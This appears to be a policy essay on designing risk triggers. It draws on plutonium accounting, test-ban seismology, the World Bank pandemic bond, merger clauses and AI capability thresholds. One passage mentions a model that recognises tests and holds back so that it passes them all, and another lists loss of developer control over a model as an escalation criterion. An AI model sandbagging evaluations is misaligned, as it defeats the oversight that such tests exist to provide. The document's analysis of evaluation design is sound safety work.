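A discrepancy can be expensive to resolve. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan could not account for 69 kg of plutonium. The missing material was probably powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, but instruments could measure that powder only to within about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out a diversion of 8 kg, which it counts as a significant quantity, and it asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the shortfall public, then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

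Kuperman and colleagues describe a dilemma for inspectors who see such a gap. If they declare a possible diversion, it may well be a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss the IAEA's deadline, which is one month for a sudden loss of separated plutonium. Frequent false alarms can also cause misses, because operators may tire of them and ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

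Lyman argued in a 2005 paper that inspectors should accept more false alarms, since the theft of enough material for a single bomb could be catastrophic. Weighing the harm of a missed theft against that of a false alarm supports his view. But at the 8-tonne plant with annual balances, quadrupling the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent would raise the chance of catching an 8 kg loss only from 6 to 23 per cent. Loosening the threshold there would help little until the measurement improves.

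Inspectors therefore use other safeguards alongside accounting. They seal tanks and containers so that opening one leaves a trace, and install cameras and radiation detectors that keep working between visits. They also inspect at short notice and look for undeclared sites where a country could turn diverted plutonium into a weapon. The IAEA treats the seals and cameras as a complement to accounting. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves and pumps.

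Accounting can still pick up what other instruments miss. In 2005, the staff who kept the plutonium accounts at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, gave the first warning that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments were not working properly, and by then the leak had been going on for about eight months.

### The 150-kiloton limit

A precise limit does not help much if the parties cannot measure precisely. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both said they would respect the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not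 count as violations.

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of this form:

m_b = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here m_b is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists estimate from explosions of known yield. The constant a depends on the geology of the test site, and because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in it produces a large error in Y.

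American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs part of the seismic waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better, so the same bomb registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher there. In a 1992 study of Soviet tests, Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Alewine Ralph used the formula magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons), with a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. This gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a test at the 150-kiloton limit. A seismologist who set a to about 4.1, to suit Nevada, would read the same magnitude as roughly 440 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at nearly three times the limit.

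US officials made some allowance for the geology, but many seismologists thought it was too small. In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. The administration repeated the charge in later reports. Also in 1984, Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated Soviet yields from surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada affects much less, and found them consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. In 1986, the New York Times reported that the CIA had changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said in 1988 that statistical studies of the Soviet tests pointed to compliance with the limit.

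More Soviet tests would not have exposed the mistake, because a wrong constant shifts every estimate in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements. The United States could have observed another fifty legal tests near the limit and counted most of them as further evidence of cheating.

The random error was also large. In the mid-1980s, the US government put the uncertainty of its seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Even with the right constant, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have appeared to exceed the limit. If that range covers 95 per cent of cases, an accuser would have had to wait for an estimate of about 268 kilotons to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of such tests. At that threshold, a test would have needed a true yield of at least about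 480 kilotons to have a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site, preferably with a method called CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and engineers could work out the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The administration claimed that this reduced the uncertainty to about 30 per cent. By the same calculation as before, the accusation threshold would fall from 268 to about 187 kilotons, and the smallest violation the accuser could reliably catch from 480 to about 233.

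In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests at close range to try out the method. The Soviet test also gave American seismologists a yield measured on site to check their formula against. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

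The original drafting partly caused the delay. The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of geological data and calibration-test yields, which would have addressed the main source of error. But the exchange was to begin only after ratification, and American opponents of ratification argued that nobody could verify the limit well enough.

### An alleged test in 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so its legal threshold is zero. Its monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller test would be illegal but hard to prove. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting such a test.

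Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. In a post quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*, he also said that China had used "decoupling" to hide its activities. Decoupling means muffling the seismic signal, for example by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity.

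The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), replied on 6 February that its network had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this reply when he rejected the accusation on 11 February, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put the time of the alleged test at 9:18 GMT and its magnitude at about 2.75 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded the signal, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Reuters report in The Annapurna Express, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) said its network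 had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not confidently establish their cause from its data alone.

The two replies are compatible, but the second is more useful because a reader could easily take the first as a finding that no test happened. If an explosion is too small for the network to identify, the result will be the same whether or not it took place, so that result should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it did. Likewise, the annual plutonium balance should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether 8 kg was lost.

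A rough calculation also leaves the question open. The Semipalatinsk formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 into about 5 tonnes of TNT, although seismologists fitted it to much larger explosions at a different site. In a 1966 American experiment, a cavity in a salt dome weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. With that much muffling, an explosion of about 380 tonnes could have produced the reported magnitude. The signal is therefore consistent with the kind of test DiNanno alleged, but earthquakes of that magnitude are also common. The US officials may have better evidence, but they have not published enough for outsiders to check the allegation.

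In such cases, the treaty lets its members vote to send inspectors to the site. But they can do so only once the treaty is in force, and nine of the countries that must ratify it first have yet to do so. As in 1974, the drafters made the best way to settle a dispute depend on ratifications that might take decades.

### Safety buffers

A drafter who is especially worried about misses can set the threshold below the level at which the danger begins. The distance between the two is a *safety buffer*. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous at a true score of 100 on some test, and the test has random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the threshold is also 100, a model that has just become dangerous will score below it half the time. To catch such a model 95 per cent of the time, the drafter must set the threshold at about 91.8.

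The lower threshold means that some harmless models will set off the trigger. A model with a true score of 95 will do so 74 per cent of the time, and one with a true score of 90 will do so 36 per cent of the time. If many models cluster just below the danger level, most alarms may be false. Reducing both errors again requires a better test. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold can rise to 96.7 without reducing detection, and a model at 90 will set off the trigger less than once in a thousand tests.

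The cost rule leads to much the same buffer. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger should fire once the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 4.8 per cent. If every true score is equally likely before measurement, that happens at a measured score of about 91.7. A drafter who uses this rule has already allowed for the greater harm of a miss and should not add a second buffer for the same reason.

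Other reasons can justify a wider buffer. Testers may not draw out a model's best performance, and a later user with better tools may add 10 points to its score. Like the wrong constant for Semipalatinsk, this is a bias, so a buffer sized for random error won't cover it. Models may also improve between tests. If scores rise by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, the buffer needs another 6 points. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tried to address this by requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. In the example, the extra 6 points would lower the threshold to about 86, and a model with a true score of 85 would then set off the trigger 44 per cent of the time.

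A buffer also works only if the parties know where the danger begins. The IAEA's 8 kg may be above that level. Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* estimates that even a builder with little technical capability could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, and 20 kilotons from 6 kg. If those estimates are right, inspectors could meet their goal and still miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

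Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help choose the capability level. They consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for that choice. Their examples from other industries include a British nuclear rule with two thresholds. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

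The second line makes a wide buffer easier to accept, because a plant in the middle range must improve but can stay open. An AI commitment could likewise require closer testing at 86 and a halt only at a higher score. A commitment with only one threshold should at least state the danger level and the buffer separately. A developer whose model scores 93 could then accept the consequence without conceding that the model is dangerous. The parties could also narrow the buffer when the test improves, without reopening the argument about what counts as danger.

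## Combining several signals and acting in stages

A drafter who cannot find one good indicator can combine several weaker ones. The trigger then needs a rule for combining them, and that rule affects misses and false alarms as much as any threshold does.

### Any one, all three, or two of three

Suppose three tests check for the same dangerous capability. Each misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

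If any one positive test sets off the trigger, it misses a dangerous model only when all three tests do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. But a harmless model avoids a false alarm only if all three tests clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to 27.1 per cent. Requiring all three tests to be positive swaps the two rates, giving 27.1 per cent misses and 0.1 per cent false alarms. A two-of-three rule errs when exactly two tests are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent) or all three are (0.1 per cent), so the rates of misses and false alarms are both 2.8 per cent.

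The last column below applies each rule to the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with a miss counting 20 times as much as a false alarm.

| Trigger fires when | Misses | False alarms | Total cost for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test is positive | 10% | 10% | 195 |
| Any one of three is positive | 0.1% | 27.1% | 258 |
| All three are positive | 27.1% | 0.1% | 272 |
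| At least two of three are positive | 2.8% | 2.8% | 55 |

Three tests joined by "any" or "all" do worse here than one test alone. Two of three isn't always the best rule, though. In this example, "all three" is best if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and "any one" is best if a miss is more than about 170 times as bad. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic could easily think a miss is that much worse.

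### Shared causes of failure

Engineers use two-of-three voting in the systems that shut down chemical plants and some nuclear reactors. Three sensors might measure the pressure in one vessel, and the plant stops if at least two of them read too high. One broken sensor then can't stop the plant, or block a shutdown when the other two detect real danger. Avoiding needless shutdowns matters because they are expensive and restarting a plant carries risks. Technicians can also take one sensor out for repair while the other two keep working. Many reactors have four sensors and shut down when two detect danger, which leaves three working during a repair.

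The benefit of combining sensors depends on them failing separately. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. The two wrong readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the computers pushed its nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

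Even a small shared cause of misses makes the "any one" rule much less reliable. Suppose one in ten of each test's misses has a cause that makes all three tests miss together. The "any one" rule then misses about 1.1 per cent of dangerous models instead of 0.1 per cent, and the "two of three" rule misses 3.3 per cent instead of 2.8. If half of the misses have a shared cause, both rules miss at least 5 per cent of dangerous models, and if all of them do, three tests are no better than one.

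Different tests of an AI model can easily fail for the same reason. If the same team runs all three tests and does a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities, a dangerous model may pass every one. A model that recognises tests and holds back may also pass them all. A drafter should therefore look for signals that would fail for different reasons, which add much more than three versions of one test. Examples are an automated test, a trial in which people attempt a task with the model's help, and records of how customers use the model.

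### The World Bank's pandemic bond

The World Bank designed a bond for epidemics that would pay out only if all of its signals were met. More than 11,000 people had died in the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, and foreign aid had arrived late. In 2017, the Bank sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged another $105 million of similar cover with insurers. As with Jamaica's bonds, investors earned interest and stood to lose money if the trigger fired. Australia, Germany and Japan helped fund the scheme, and any payout would go to the world's poorest countries. The prospectus was 386 pages long (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*).

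Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, and the larger of two outbreaks killed almost 2,300 people. By June 2019, the country had almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, enough for investors in the riskier class of bonds to lose 60 per cent of their $95 million, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. But the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The virus had crossed into Uganda, where only a few people were known to have died, so the insurance paid nothing. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* adds that more people may have died in Uganda than were recorded.

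Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that critics should have objected to the definition of the event. The Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics that spread across several countries, and this one stayed almost entirely in Congo. That is a fair defence of the trigger, much like the defence of Jamaica's bond after Hurricane Beryl. It is a weaker defence of the Bank, whose brochure promised payment "within days of an outbreak", as the Center for Global Development points out, but nobody who had read the terms could have expected that.

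Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* counts seven conditions that had to hold at once for a coronavirus. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six, and Euromoney reported one more after a clarification from the Bank. The table shows when covid-19 met them. "Borrowing countries", which include China, are those that can borrow from either of the Bank's two main lending arms.

| Condition | When covid-19 met it |
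|---|---|
| At least one borrowing country affected | At the start, in China |
| At least 250 cases | Before late February 2020 |
| At least 250 deaths in borrowing countries | Before late February |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | About 27 February, when Iran reported 26 |
| At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 23 March |
| Confirmed cases above 20 per cent of all cases | By the first calculation, on 9 April |
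| Exponential growth of cases in borrowing countries | 31 March, confirmed in mid-April |

AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, used 12 weeks of case reports for the growth test. The first period began on 31 December, so it included China's early surge and the sharp slowdown that followed. According to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet*, the decline in China outweighed the growth in other borrowing countries, and on 9 April AIR reported that no payout was due. The Gulf Times noted that more than 100,000 people had died of covid-19 by then.

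The test was also hard to predict. The rating agency DBRS Morningstar applied the prescribed formula and estimated that the result could turn positive in late May, once the early Chinese cases dropped out of the calculation. In its next report, in mid-April, AIR found that it already had. The bond then released $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus. The Bank divided the money among 64 countries, which had received all of it by the end of September.

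The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so a severe crisis was visible much earlier. His point seems stronger, because the cost of containing an epidemic can rise so fast that a trigger that fires late has partly failed. The Center for Global Development cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later.

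### The cost of requiring every condition

Suppose a trigger requires seven conditions, each of which holds 95 per cent of the time in a true emergency. If the conditions fail independently, all seven will hold in only about 70 per cent of emergencies (0.95 to the seventh power), so the trigger will miss about three in ten, although each condition looks reliable by itself. For the trigger to catch 95 per cent of emergencies, each condition would have to hold about 99.3 per cent of the time.

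The bond's conditions were not independent. An outbreak with 250 deaths will have at least 250 cases, and if those deaths are in borrowing countries, at least one such country is affected. This overlap makes the real miss rate lower than the calculated one, but it also made the contract longer, because some conditions were added without making it more selective.

Extra conditions soon prevent too few false alarms to justify the emergencies they miss. If a minor outbreak meets each condition 10 per cent of the time, three independent conditions reduce false alarms to 1 in 1,000 minor outbreaks and miss 14 per cent of emergencies. Four more reduce false alarms to 1 in 10 million, which hardly anyone needs, and raise misses to 30 per cent. Requiring any six of the seven would catch about 96 per cent of emergencies. For covid-19, that rule would have paid no later than the first report on 9 April,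 when growth was the only condition not met. This would have saved only about a week, because most of the delay came from the 12-week wait.

The designers were strict partly because investors wanted an objective and legally binding description of when they would lose their money. Each added condition also made a payout less likely and the cover cheaper. The World Bank still had to offer interest 6.5 percentage points above the interbank rate on the safer class of bonds and 11.1 points above it on the riskier one (World Bank, 2017). Early case counts are also volatile, and Meenan suggests that 12 weeks may have been a compromise between speed and stable data.

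Nobody outside the negotiations knows why they added the growth test. Madhav and colleagues think it may have reassured investors that an epidemic would still be getting worse when the money arrived. In their example, a simpler trigger pays after 20 deaths from the Nipah virus. If 40 people catch it, half recover, and the last patient is the twentieth to die, the payout comes when the outbreak is over. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the test, because no earlier bond had one and the added complexity gave them an excuse to charge more. Olga Jonas, an economist who spent three decades at the World Bank, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. Whatever the motive, the Bank could have bought cheaper cover more openly by raising the number of deaths required.

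The scheme also had a cash window, a smaller fund that a steering body could spend at its discretion. It provided $61.4 million for the two Ebola outbreaks in Congo that the insurance did not cover. With the cash window, the scheme could pay out if all the trigger conditions held or if the steering body approved. Such a fund can correct misses but not false alarms, and Madhav and colleagues know of no epidemic scheme with a similar remedy for false alarms. They recommend written rules for spending the money, so that countries know what to expect.

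The World Bank did not renew the insurance. The Pandemic Fund (2025), a later source of money for poorer countries, uses one main trigger for emergency finance. When the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, the fund's board considers whether to pay. This trigger is much simpler, but it would not always have been faster. The WHO declared such an emergency for covid-19 on 30 January 2020, 11 weeks before the bond paid, but it did not declare one for the larger Ebola outbreak in Congo until July 2019, almost a year after that outbreak began.

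### Staged triggers

The bond had only one trigger, but aid was most useful early and the evidence was reliable only late. In a staged trigger, a sensitive first level starts cheap steps, such as closer testing, and a stricter level starts the expensive ones. The cost rule allows the first level to be sensitive because a false alarm there does little harm.

Health authorities in Africa's meningitis belt work this way. Under WHO guidance from 2014, a district of 30,000 to 100,000 people goes on alert at 3 suspected cases per 100,000 residents in a week. Officials then investigate, send samples to a laboratory and prepare for an epidemic. At 10 cases per 100,000, they start mass vaccination. Jamaica's bond also has several levels, but they only change how much it pays, with more for a stronger storm. In the meningitis system, the investigation and laboratory tests at the alert stage also give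 officials better evidence for the next decision.

Suppose a developer gives the earlier 1,000 models three quick tests, and the first level fires if any one is positive. It flags nearly all of the 50 dangerous models and about 257 harmless ones. The developer then gives those 307 or so models a thorough test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. About 47 dangerous models and 13 harmless ones go on to the costly step. Giving all 1,000 models the thorough test would catch about the same number of dangerous ones, but would take more than three times as many thorough tests and produce 48 false alarms instead of 13.

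A staged trigger is also a kind of "all" rule, because a dangerous model must set off both levels before the costly step follows. If the quick tests miss a dangerous model, it never reaches the thorough test, so the first level has to be very sensitive. A developer that dislikes the costly step could also go on testing indefinitely. To prevent this, the drafter can add a deadline, after which the costly step applies unless the thorough test has cleared the model.

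### Warning levels for biological risk

AI developers often define their highest biological threshold by an end result, such as helping someone create a new biological weapon. Nobody can ethically test that from start to finish, so evaluators rely on evidence about separate parts of the process. In practice, this makes the threshold an "all" rule, because evaluators need evidence on every step to conclude that a model has crossed it, so one doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. The threshold may then stop guiding decisions, as when Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the higher of its two weapons thresholds but added safeguards anyway.

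A 2026 proposal would keep such thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern a bottleneck in making a weapon and use results a developer can collect, such as how long people take to finish a step with the model's help or how often someone has to correct the model. The developer would state in advance which results require more protection. Preparing this way would also address the warning in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that the response to a model with dangerous biological abilities could otherwise be improvised.

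The proposal would let partial evidence count, but this moves it closer to an "any" rule, which produces more false alarms. If a developer tracks ten bottlenecks and each measure has an independent 10 per cent false-alarm rate, 65 per cent of harmless models will set off at least one alarm. A model might also speed up one step without making a weapon easier to build, because a different step is the real obstacle. Warning levels therefore suit minor responses better than a halt, and a drafter could require progress on several bottlenecks before a drastic step. The proposal doesn't specify levels, so experts would still have to choose the bottlenecks and set a level for each.

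The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a biosafety threshold at which a model may need "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A staged commitment would split this threshold in two, requiring further assessment at a lower level of evidence and stronger safeguards at a higher one.

### Escalating AI incidents before harm is confirmed

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria, including whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they only need to share information or offer support, and "discard" otherwise.

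Three kinds of event escalate without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model. Gomez and colleagues argue that in these cases there may be little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer may know that someone stole its model but not what the thief does with it. They cite as a precedent the WHO's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. They note that California's SB 53, by contrast, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if harm such as death or injury follows.

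The case for escalating early is strong if the result is a call to other governments, because a false alarm would then do little harm. The same evidence would be a weaker basis for shutting down a model.

Gomez and colleagues tried the scale on ten incidents and variations of them. Five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. One alert concerned an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had got into the database in under three minutes. The weakness had caused little harm, but it could have been serious if attackers had found it.

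An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Users of the scale assess AI's role before they check the list of events that escalate immediately, so uncertainty about AI's role can stop a case that would have escalated despite uncertainty about harm. Discarding this case may have been right, since the accused already knew some toxicology. But in the first days of a real attack, investigators may not know whether the attacker used AI. The scale allows for different levels of confidence about AI's role, and a low level should be enough to escalate the most serious events.

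Two of the escalations seem to have depended on the assessors' judgement. One involved sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, and the other involved psychological harm to chatbot users. The scale groups related incidents and escalates them if their combined severity reaches level 4 of 5. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases met this threshold, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all ten incidents were notable enough to attract attention. A trial on several hundred routine complaints would show how often the scale escalates something minor.

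The scale also needs signals from outside the AI companies. Gomez and Machado (2026) note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

Some harms never stop, so a trigger that fires whenever they exist would fire permanently. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues would measure a normal level of such harm and escalate when the rate rises well above it. This approach can miss a rise if it combines different groups. The pandemic bond's growth test combined many countries, so a decline in China hid the rise elsewhere. A developer would likewise need separate baselines for groups such as teenagers or the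 users of a new product.

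## Wording the condition

After choosing the signals and thresholds, the drafter has to write them into a sentence that other people will apply, perhaps years later and with a lot of money at stake. The main choice is how much of its meaning to fix in advance.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit can be a rule ("no more than 55 miles per hour") or a standard ("no faster than is reasonable"). In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write, because legislators have to study roads and accidents before anyone drives. They can skip that study if they write a standard, but it takes more work to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and every court has to decide.

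Whether a precise trigger is cheaper than a vague one depends largely on how often people will use it. Suppose a precise trigger costs $500,000 to research and write and $5,000 to apply each time. A vague one costs $50,000 to write and $95,000 to apply, mostly in fees for experts and lawyers. The precise trigger costs $450,000 more at the start and saves $90,000 per use, so it breaks even at five uses. A use is any time someone has to check the condition, whether or not the trigger fires. An AI capability threshold may never be crossed, but the developer has to check every major model against it, so a precise trigger can be worth writing even for a rare event.

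A standard is also more useful than a rule when the triggering events are hard to predict. A company can lose its value through fraud, a lost customer, a flood or a new competitor. A drafter who wrote a rule for each would spend most of the effort on events that never happen, while a standard lets the decider study only the event that occurs.

Rules and standards also fail in different ways. A rule misfires on cases its drafter didn't foresee, as the pandemic bond's growth test did with covid-19. Kaplow points out that the fault is often the rule's simplicity, which is separate from whether its content is fixed in advance, since a rule can have many exceptions and a court can apply a standard crudely. But a drafter can only write the exceptions they think of. A standard covers unforeseen cases, but the parties then have to argue about whether it applies, and the party that would have to pay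 usually has better information and a stronger motive to argue. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule because they can more easily find out what it requires.

### The clause that lets a buyer leave a merger

Merger lawyers have used the "material adverse effect" standard for decades. It lets the buyer back out of the deal if the company suffers such an effect between the signing of the merger agreement and the closing, when the buyer pays and takes over the company. That period can last months.

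The clause usually opens with a general test: any event that has a material adverse effect on the company's business, results or financial condition. This test is circular and contains no figure. A list of exceptions follows, typically for recessions, wars, natural disasters, changes in the law and industry-wide trouble. Exceptions to those exceptions then bring an industry-wide problem back in if it affects this company disproportionately. If sales fall by 20 per cent across the industry and by 45 per cent at the company, the buyer can rely on the fall, although agreements differ on whether it may count all 45 points or only the extra 25. Ronald Gilson and Alan Schwartz argued in *Understanding MACs* (2005) that this structure gives the buyer the risks nobody controls and leaves the seller with those it can influence, so the seller keeps looking after the business until closing.

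Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, refused for years to find that a target had suffered a material adverse effect. In the leading case, *In re IBP* (2001), Tyson Foods had agreed to buy IBP, a meat packer, for $30 a share. IBP's first-quarter earnings then came in 64 per cent below the previous year's, and accounting fraud came to light at a subsidiary. The clause in the agreement had no exceptions for the industry or the weather, which should have helped Tyson. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine, applying New York law, still ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. He read the clause as a backstop against unknown events that threaten a company's earning power for a long time, because someone who buys a whole company is buying many years of profits. One bad quarter did not qualify, since IBP's business was known for having them. In 2008, another Delaware judge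 wrote that the buyer bears a heavy burden and that it was not a coincidence that no buyer had yet met it.

Fresenius, a German health care group, met this standard in 2018. It had agreed to pay $4.3 billion for Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. In each of the next four quarters, Akorn's revenue fell by between 27 and 34 per cent from a year earlier, and its operating income fell by 84, 89, 292 and 134 per cent (a fall of more than 100 per cent means a profit became a loss). New competitors had entered the market for its main products, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster saw no sign that the decline was ending. He also found that Akorn's laboratory data were so unreliable that fixing the problems would cost about $900 million, or 21 per cent of the company's agreed value. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld his decision that December.

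Judges had gradually made the standard clearer. After the two cases, a lawyer could say that one quarter down 64 per cent did not meet it, but that a year of worse results with no recovery in sight did. Laster warned readers against treating any one percentage as a bright line, so cases between the two remain open to argument. Drafters of AI commitments can't count on this process, because no court has developed case law on what "significant" help to an attacker means.

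### Bargaining power, and a number instead

A clause that is almost never triggered can still change what the parties do. In September 2020, the luxury group LVMH tried to get out of its $16 billion purchase of the jeweller Tiffany, arguing among other things that the pandemic had caused a material adverse effect. No court ruled on the claim. In October, the companies settled on $131.50 a share instead of $135, which saved LVMH about $425 million. A seller can rationally agree to such a cut even if it expects to win. If losing the deal would cost it $1 billion and it sees a 5 per cent chance that the buyer would win in court, a price cut of up to $50 million is worthwhile, even before counting legal fees and delay. The definition of AGI in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI carried similar stakes.

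Vague wording gives leverage only to someone who can invoke the clause. For a company's own safety policy there may be no such person, in which case the vagueness mostly benefits the company. California's SB 53 does penalise a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, but the state would first have to prove that the model had crossed the developer's threshold, which is hard if the threshold has no agreed meaning.

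Lenders usually prefer a numerical trigger. A loan covenant might require a borrower to keep its debt at or below 4.0 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and to report the ratio every quarter. With $400 million of debt and $110 million of earnings, the ratio is 3.6. If earnings fall to $99 million, it rises to 4.04 and the borrower is in breach, although a judge would reject the idea that a 10 per cent fall is a material adverse effect. In a 2002 study, Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner found covenant breaches in about 30 per cent of the loans they examined, often when the borrower was not in financial distress. Lenders can tolerate so many false alarms because a breach usually leads to a conversation, and the lender can waive it. Frequent checks also favour a rule by Kaplow's reasoning, since a lender could hardly litigate a standard every three months.

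Using a number shifts some of the argument to how terms are defined. "Earnings" may or may not include a one-off legal settlement or the savings that managers expect from a reorganisation. Accounting rules can also change. In 2019, new international rules put most leases on company balance sheets as liabilities, which could push a borrower over its limit without any change in its business. Loan agreements often guard against this by requiring the ratio to be calculated under the accounting rules in force at signing.

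### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

AI companies' cyber thresholds are closer to the merger clause than to the covenant. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. Reaching Critical was supposed to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical under this wording in September 2026. The company is now rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but a drafter can learn a good deal from the 2025 version.

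A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce, when given tools, zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is to invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

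| Words | What two careful readers could dispute | A definition that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "existing bottlenecks" | Whether a bottleneck still exists once a rival's model has removed it | Obstacles facing an attacker who has only the tools available on a stated date |
| "operationally relevant" | Whether a flaw in little-used software counts | A flaw in software with at least a stated number of users that lets an attacker run commands |
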